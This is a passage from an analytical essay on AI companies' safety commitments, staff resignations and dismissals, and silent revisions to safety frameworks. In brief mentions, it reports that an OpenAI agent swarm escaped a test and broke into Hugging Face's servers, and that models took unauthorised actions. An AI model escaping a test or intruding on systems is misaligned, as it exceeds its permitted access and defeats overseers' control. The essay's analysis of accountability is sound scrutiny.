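Tom Cunningham, who worked on OpenAI's economic research team, outside the safety teams, made a similar complaint. He left accusing the company of silencing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and must take responsibility for outcomes. A spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work. If Cunningham is right, OpenAI may filter inconvenient findings on any subject, which would make its treatment of AGI research less unusual than Kokotajlo's account implies.

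Robinson's criticism is about competence. He led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major products, and resigned after three and a half years with an essay in *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises press coverage of the essay. Robinson argued that OpenAI releases systems and fixes problems as they appear, and that this trial and error guarantees failures that grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, and wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or running a reactor.

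A company could have all these faults and still fund every project in its research agenda. More relevant is Robinson's account of daily work, in which he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. People that busy have little time to check whether the work follows a policy, which is one way decoupling could persist. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security and monitoring. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, but wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone.

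Sharma's letter is harder to interpret. *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* (Global News) reports that he was proud of his work at Anthropic and had achieved what he hoped to there, but was leaving over a "whole series of interconnected crises" that included bioterrorism as well as AI. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society at large. Anthropic did not reply to Gizmodo before publication. Critics can cite the remark about the organisation, but Sharma did not say which values it had set aside or whether any research suffered. His reasons seem to have been largely personal. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI also resigned publicly within the same week.

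Benton left Anthropic's safety team because he wanted to work on outside oversight, and was about to join METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that the public cannot know what is happening at the frontier, so a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside finding out. He doubts that governments will restrain AI development while that remains true. He wants companies to report incidents and near-misses, publish frameworks that meet a minimum standard, and let independent assessors check that they comply.

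Someone can hold all these views and still believe that the safety team he left was doing honest work. Benton does say that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. This somewhat supports the critic's second premise, that conduct falls short of the agenda, though he doesn't name a project that Anthropic promised and neglected. His explanation also weakens the third premise, because competition would affect a sincere company too.

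Many people leave without giving a public reason. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, its former head of mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, who had run ethics for less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also mentions a *Wired* report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. Losing so many leaders at once could disrupt research, but without knowing why they left, an outsider can't tell whether the company was neglecting its safety agenda or changing the people in charge of it.

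### Recklessness and pretence

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, in a post that Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood this well but felt locked in a race and believed they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

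Coxon also addressed the suspicion that warnings of extinction are advertising. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", he wrote, adding that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to Coxon, who could hear private conversations that outsiders cannot, executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose mild words for the press to sound sensible. If the warnings were marketing, one would expect people to sound more frightened in public than among colleagues.

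Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported Benton. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, vouched for Hubinger's sincerity, pointing out that he took up this work years before anyone could get rich from language models.

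Researchers outside these companies share the fear. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Many researchers think the danger is far smaller, and all these numbers are guesses about an unprecedented event, but they make it unlikely that marketing departments invented the fear.

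However, people can fear a disaster without intending to carry out their plan against it. A mayor who is terrified of floods may still announce a flood barrier that the council never means to pay for. Coxon's evidence about what people believe counts heavily against the critics who regard talk of extinction as a sales technique, but it reveals much less about whether Anthropic or OpenAI meant to do the research in their agendas.

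The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" later. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, in a job that gave him no special view of the safety budget.

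Coxon's testimony supports a charge of recklessness much better than one of safety-washing. A company that does not realise its product could kill people is negligent, but one whose senior staff expect that it might, and build it anyway, is much more to blame. Coxon's critics could reply that continuing is reasonable if a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. People could disagree about whether the race is justified while agreeing that every safety agenda was sincere.

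Hubinger went further than Coxon in one respect. He wrote that Anthropic is "trying its best" but does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to. This need not mean that the agenda was empty, because "Core Views" said in 2023 that nobody knew how hard the problem was and that it might have no solution. Having no plan three years later would embarrass a company that had promised a solution by a certain date, but it doesn't contradict "Core Views". Hubinger's frankness also makes it harder to believe that Anthropic tightly controls what its researchers say to protect its image, although such frankness could itself improve that image.

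### Turnover, publicity and silence

Kokotajlo's figures imply that about 14 of 30 people, or 47 per cent, left within several months. At an assumed normal turnover of 15 per cent a year, a group of 30 would lose four or five people. OpenAI lost about three times as many from this group in less time, which ordinary turnover can't easily explain.

An unusual year might explain some of the departures. After Altman's firing and return in November 2023, three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and six months later the company dissolved its Superalignment team. Friends who have worked closely together also tend to leave together, so the 14 departures were not 14 independent judgments of the company. Some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, as Kokotajlo said, and he still had friends working on AGI safety there.

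People were also leaving other parts of OpenAI. In September 2024 three of its most senior executives, Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced their departures on the same day, as NBC DFW noted in its report on the closure of the AGI Readiness team. Murati and McGrew were among the leaders who had refused Superalignment's requests for chips, so people on both sides of that dispute left within five months of each other. The departures of summer 2026 also came during a wider turnover of senior executives, as the company prepared to go public.

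A fair test would compare the departure rates of a company's safety researchers and its other researchers. Suppose that 30 per cent of the safety researchers left in a year. If 28 per cent of the others left too, something was wrong with the company as a whole, or rivals were hiring researchers of all kinds. If only 12 per cent did, something was probably wrong with the company's treatment of safety. Kokotajlo's count includes no comparison group, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

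Publicity can also make protest seem a more common reason for leaving than it is. Researchers who leave to spend more time with their children, or for higher pay, rarely write an open letter about it. If 40 safety researchers leave a company, ten of them in protest, and only those ten explain why, the public hears of ten departures and may conclude that everyone who leaves is protesting. The size of the audience is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a day, but others had said much the same before him, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. He posted during a run of hacking incidents involving AI agents, so many people were ready to listen.

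Legal agreements and money can keep critics quiet. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement not to disparage the company and to keep that agreement secret. Those who refused risked losing equity. After the journalist Kelsey Piper asked about these terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take away anyone's equity for refusing to sign, which former employees thought would be a big change of policy. Quiet exits before then are therefore weak evidence that the people leaving were content.

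Shares can discourage criticism even without such an agreement, since a former employee who damages the company's reputation may reduce the value of their own holding. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their first shares. Coxon left two months before that point, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticised at least as sharply. His losses suggest that he believed what he wrote and rule out a crude financial motive, but they don't show that his predictions are accurate.

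Where researchers go after they leave is also informative. Leike moved from OpenAI to nearly the same job at Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Researchers who make such moves are rejecting one employer but still believe that a company can do safety research, so their choices count against OpenAI more than against published agendas in general. Having a new employer also gives them a motive to think badly of the old one. Some researchers have moved in the opposite direction, including Tomek Korbak, who worked on aligning language models at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI.

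Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in 2024, describes a cycle its author had seen at other technology companies. Executives favour a safety or ethics team for a while, but their enthusiasm fades, commercial incentives take over and the team gradually loses its funding. Some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Leike's experience fits this cycle well, except that one of Kahn's sources thought his team had been short of chips from the start. In Platformer's account the company's early support is real, so the later decline is drift. To show positioning instead, a critic needs evidence from the months just after an agenda was published, and most resignations come later than that.

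### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The *Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. As of 3 October nobody had publicly identified the organisation or said what the information was, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). By then Greg Casar, a member of Congress, had said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers.

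In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. He later said that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and he pointed out that this communication was his job.

The three researchers gave their side about a week after the dismissals in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). The letter describes three rather different cases. Korbak had tried to follow the rules for dealing with METR while the company was still writing them. Balesni had been arranging commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to notice bad behaviour. He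 said he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

According to the letter, Wang's case involved no outside organisation. An executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. The researchers also denied being the source of a news story about new kinds of model that are harder to monitor.

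OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more specific explanation. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

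Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have shared something against OpenAI's rules, but in good faith, for the sake of safety, and when the rules were unclear. To judge whether the punishment was fair, an outsider would need to know what they shared and how the company treats engineers or salespeople who make similar mistakes.

OpenAI had fired people for alleged leaks before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on an AI safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had previously spent time on that team (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner said the company told him that a memo he had written about security was the reason he was fired and not just warned. In *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, Mowshowitz concluded that this, if true, looked like retaliation. Still, five people are too few to establish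 a pattern. Safety researchers also have more reason than most employees to talk to outsiders, so they would probably get into trouble over confidentiality rules more often even if the company enforced them evenly.

The dismissals don't fit the positioning explanation as well as they might seem to. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy, and Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases, the subject of a paper the company had published weeks earlier. If OpenAI valued that agenda mainly for its effect on the public, firing two of the people behind it badly undercut that purpose. Either the company thought the breach was serious, or it cared more about controlling information than about looking devoted to safety.

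The letter is also one of the more favourable accounts of OpenAI's culture. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that until the week of their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns, disagree openly and draw on the expertise of independent organisations. Robinson, who worked there at the same time, called the culture broken. Korbak's group had a tactical reason to praise the old norms, since they were asking the company to return to them, but they also had a fresh grievance and so little reason to invent them.

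They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and say clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Altman had publicly committed on 12 September to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Whether METR and others receive that access will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the competing accounts of three dismissals.

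### Arguments for leaving and for staying

A week after the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once played down warnings about AI because he loved his research and could not face the idea that it might do harm, which he called motivated reasoning. He asked readers to consider whether they want to contribute to work that may endanger humanity.

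Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He writes that the companies have given safety research a lower priority, but gives no figures. He rejects the argument that each company must arrive first because its rivals would behave worse, since he thinks none of them is ready to build such systems safely. He suggests that researchers instead join organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio said openly that LawZero needed people, so his warning was also a recruitment appeal, as OpenAI's 2023 announcement was.

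He also conceded there are real reasons to stay. People inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. Benton's former colleagues worry that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Hubinger evidently believes his work is worth continuing, despite his estimate of the risk. Even Kokotajlo, who wished he had left sooner, thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI.

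Staff can also pressure an employer collectively. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that, partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Those employees could not have threatened to withdraw their work if they had already resigned. But the pressure did not stop the race, since OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

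Whether a resignation reduces risk overall depends largely on whether the company replaces the researcher. Suppose a researcher's work reduces risk by 10 arbitrary units a year. If a replacement would achieve a reduction of 8, the researcher can more than make up the difference with outside work that reduces risk by 3. If the company leaves the post empty, the outside work has to reduce risk by more than 10. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team when its two leaders left, which suggests that a company may not replace people who resign in protest. But a team that gets a small fraction of the chips it needs may be achieving so little that its members would add little risk by leaving.

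Kokotajlo warned that the majority view inside a company and its employees' incentives shape what employees consider reasonable, so they are likely to conclude that their own company winning is good for humanity. So when informed people stay, that is weaker evidence that the company's safety agenda is sincere than it first appears, particularly if they own shares. Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come largely from outside.

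If many researchers follow Bengio's advice, later departures will be harder to interpret. The people who worry most will already have left, and those who remain will be less inclined to resign over safety or complain about a shortage of chips. A company could then neglect its agenda more than OpenAI did in 2024, and almost nobody would resign in protest.

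## What happened to safety promises after publication

A company can break a safety promise or rewrite it. Outsiders have studied the rewriting mainly in safety frameworks, because most agendas are too vague to test. A framework may set requirements that outsiders can check, such as a round of tests every three months or a pause until certain safeguards are ready. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

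Frameworks are only indirect evidence about agendas, since a company could loosen its testing rules and still do all the research it announced. But the same leaders approve both kinds of document for much the same audience, so how they treat the precise promises in frameworks is a reasonable guide to how seriously they take the vague ones in agendas. The connection is closer at Anthropic, because its current agenda, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is part of its framework.

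### Measuring silent revision

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and any explanations they had published for their changes. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, promise by promise, and recorded 710 commitment instances, counting a promise once for each pair in which it appears.

Zhu treats any statement that a developer will do something as a commitment, whether the verb is "must" or "may". Zhu counts a change as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a test result. Rewording that keeps the same force does not count.

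For each material change, Zhu asked what people would learn if they read only the developer's own account of the revision. If they would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction, the change is announced. If they would learn only that commitments of this kind had changed, it is partially announced. If they would learn neither, it is silent. With A, P and S for the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, there are two silent revision rates:

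strict rate = (S + P) / (A + P + S)

lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its policy when it moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partially announced and 27 as silent. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is therefore 31 per cent (27/86). The strict rate also counts partially announced changes and is 67 per cent (58/86).

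Anthropic had promised, for instance, to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in some circumstances. Zhu classifies the removal of this promise as announced because Anthropic explained that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments of this sort. Anthropic had also promised a full assessment whenever a model had a fourfold increase in effective compute. It announced a new reporting schedule but didn't mention that it was dropping this trigger, so Zhu classifies the change as partially announced. Anthropic also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, without announcing the change.

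Anthropic's account of this revision was the longest in the study, at more than 14,000 words, but listed only three separate items. Across the eight revisions that came with an account, developers who listed more items tended to leave less unidentified (a rank correlation of −0.58). The correlation with length was weaker (−0.24), and eight cases are too few to measure either precisely.

A redline, which marks every edit in the text, would have shown all 86 changes. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. This may be only because a redline of a complete rewrite is hard to read. However, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions in a change log, and the log's entry for version 3.0 consists of one sentence that calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and another that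 links to the announcement.

### What developers left out

The company xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no silent revision rate. Zhu's results for the other eight were:

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
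| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

OpenAI promised in the first version of its Preparedness Framework to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The second version has only a clause that lets OpenAI use outside evaluators at its discretion, and none of the 12 items in the company's change log mentions the difference. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the number and the dates, and said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

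A company can also loosen a promise openly. Meta used to say it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and its change log records the switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Most changes to existing commitments went in the same direction as Meta's. Of 306 such changes across all 12 pairs, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Those 230 changes make up 48 per cent of all material changes when 173 new commitments are included, more than half of which came from Meta's latest revision, Anthropic's version 3.0 and a handful of others. These counts do not measure whether the new commitments are worth as much as the old ones.

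Developers were also less forthcoming about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So developers were about as likely to omit a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but when they mentioned a weakening, they were more often vague about its direction. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every 12 months and described the change as "adjusting the update cadence".

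In Anthropic's rewrite, the two strict figures are nearly equal, at 77 per cent for weakenings and 75 per cent for strengthenings, but there were only four strengthenings.

### Why the accounts are incomplete

Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. One is structural secrecy, which Diane Vaughan used to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warning signs. In an organisation of specialists, each group sees only its own small departures from the rules, so nobody sees the total. At an AI company, the security team might revise one chapter of a framework and the testing team another, while whoever writes the change log records only the themes that leadership discussed. Many changes would then go unmentioned without anyone hiding them.

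The other explanation is decoupling, Meyer and Rowan's term for a lasting gap between displayed policy and practice. An organisation that displays its policies to win approval can be expected to say more about what it adds to them than about what it loosens. Structural secrecy gives no reason to expect this bias, since specialists would overlook good news as readily as bad. Zhu therefore thinks the many partly identified changes fit structural secrecy, and the extra silence about weakened policies fits decoupling.

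Zhu declines to infer intent from either pattern. The people who write change logs may simply be proud of the new measures they designed, and the public record shows only what outsiders could have learned. The case for decoupling is also weaker than the gap between 70 and 52 per cent suggests, because that gap depends on how one distinguishes announced changes from partially announced ones.

This line is the least reliable part of the study. No human other than Zhu independently coded the changes. Claude models helped with the first pass and did the later checks, so agreement between the two may reflect the models' shared tendencies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies studied. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes while holding the hypothesis being tested.

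In one check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. On whether changes were announced, their agreement with Zhu was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The strict rate seems fairly robust, at 52 and 55 per cent in the sample by the two models' coding and 58 per cent by Zhu's. The lenient rate is less so, as it fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases.

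The rate also depends on the unit of counting. If a company announces in general terms that it has loosened a chapter, counting that chapter as ten commitments instead of three changes the result. Counted by section, the strict rate is 49 per cent. Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually bad at disclosing changes. Still, even by the lowest strict estimate, people who trust a developer's own account will miss about half of what changed.

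### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Zhu's rates weight every change equally, regardless of importance. Anthropic did announce the change in version 3.0 that caused the most anger, which was dropping its pledge to pause.

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped its required safety procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements for more capable models. The company committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with these procedures. In October 2024 it replaced the sentence containing that commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. The company instead wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

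This was partly true, because other passages still required a pause. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop training a model that needed stronger security until that security was in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

The commitment had an exception from the start, which GovAI traces through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. This exception was in a footnote, and many people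 who knew the policy thought the pledge was firm.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models able to squeeze two years of AI progress into one:

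- Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The delay lasts only as long as the lead.
- Every competitor with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic's own measures are weaker than theirs.

In return, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. The company also keeps a much clearer record of its roadmap goals than it left of the policy rewrite. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of former goals, so anyone can compare what Anthropic promised in February about automated searches for jailbreaks with its report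 that it met the goal in October, almost three months early.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* more bluntly, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

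Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more emphasis on flaws in the old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that people generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in time without a pause that might last years, or something equally drastic.

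Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either, and a pause by one company during that time would look like a false alarm. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger enormous costs.

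On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had mitigated the risks of misalignment. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. A critic could say that Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models were reaching it. However, Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all its more capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one on 10 February. Karnofsky had also been pushing for changes to the policy for about a year.

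His account contains evidence that the old policy was at least partly sincere, since the policy led engineers to rebuild production systems. He believes Anthropic would never have made its models so resistant to certain jailbreaks without something like it, because the work needed help from many busy departments with other priorities.

### The critics' answer

Few of the critics argue that Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. But Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Anthropic should never have published the policy, and that people who break promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz agrees, and thanks the company for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word later.

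The dispute is therefore mostly about what Anthropic had led people to believe. Habryka recalls its employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and called such objections lazy. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Hubinger maintains that he was right, because he had said only that the policy set clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answers that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

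Another commenter calls the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" that people had relied on when choosing careers. Karnofsky guesses that there is some truth in this but is surprised at how few specifics he has seen about who promised what to whom. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

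For more than two years, Anthropic benefited from a pledge that looked firmer than it was, and its staff defended the firm reading to sceptics. That is safety-washing in the sense that does not require intent, but it falls well short of proving that Anthropic published the policy for show. Hubinger and others may have believed what they said, and the policy did change how the company worked. Mowshowitz, however, thinks outsiders cannot reasonably regard such a useful misunderstanding as an accident, particularly since people had earlier got a similar impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

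GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They still wanted Anthropic to bind itself more where doing so would be easy, for example by committing minimum staff or money to its roadmap goals, which would have given outsiders something to check beyond stated intentions.

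In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company did so on 30 November. Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pause has lasted only a few days, so it does not yet meet that test. No rule required the pause, so Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

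### The promises to the White House

Some promises remain unchanged, but companies may not keep them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and research risks to society. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether each of the 16 companies had kept its commitments.

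The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). The average was 53 per cent, and Apple came last with 13.

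These scores measure public disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfill the other seven privately and get no credit. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail, so relying on disclosure probably affected the scores for protecting model weights, where at least ten companies got zero.

The scoring was also sometimes lenient. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. The researchers also could not tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did or whether companies were already doing these things.

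OpenAI's first place shows that a company's disclosure can differ greatly from its performance. The scores cover the period in which OpenAI denied its Superalignment team the chips it had promised and then closed the team. OpenAI still earned the point for advancing AI safety research, as did 11 other companies, because it had published enough to show that it was doing some.

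## Other explanations for the gaps, and the costs companies have accepted

The charge's third premise is that positioning best explains the gap between a company's agenda and its conduct. Competition may instead have made a sincere promise too expensive to keep, or the company's leaders may have changed their minds. The company may have moved safety work out of the teams outsiders were watching, people within it may disagree, or it may have promised more than anyone could deliver. Several of these causes can act at once, but each predicts something different.

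### Competition

Suppose two developers would both rather slow down together than race, but each would rather race than slow down alone. Each can sincerely promise caution and still break the promise when it begins to doubt the other. If this explains the broken promises, we should expect companies to make their promises depend on what rivals do, ask for rules that bind everyone, and keep their promises once their rivals do.

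Much of what companies said in 2026 fits this explanation. Anthropic gave it as the reason for dropping its pledge to pause. In September, Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that a company that holds back on its own can lose ground, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

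A company looking for an excuse would say the same things, so what companies do is better evidence. On 14 August, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training anyway (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Companies can evidently still act cautiously under competition, although it is harder.

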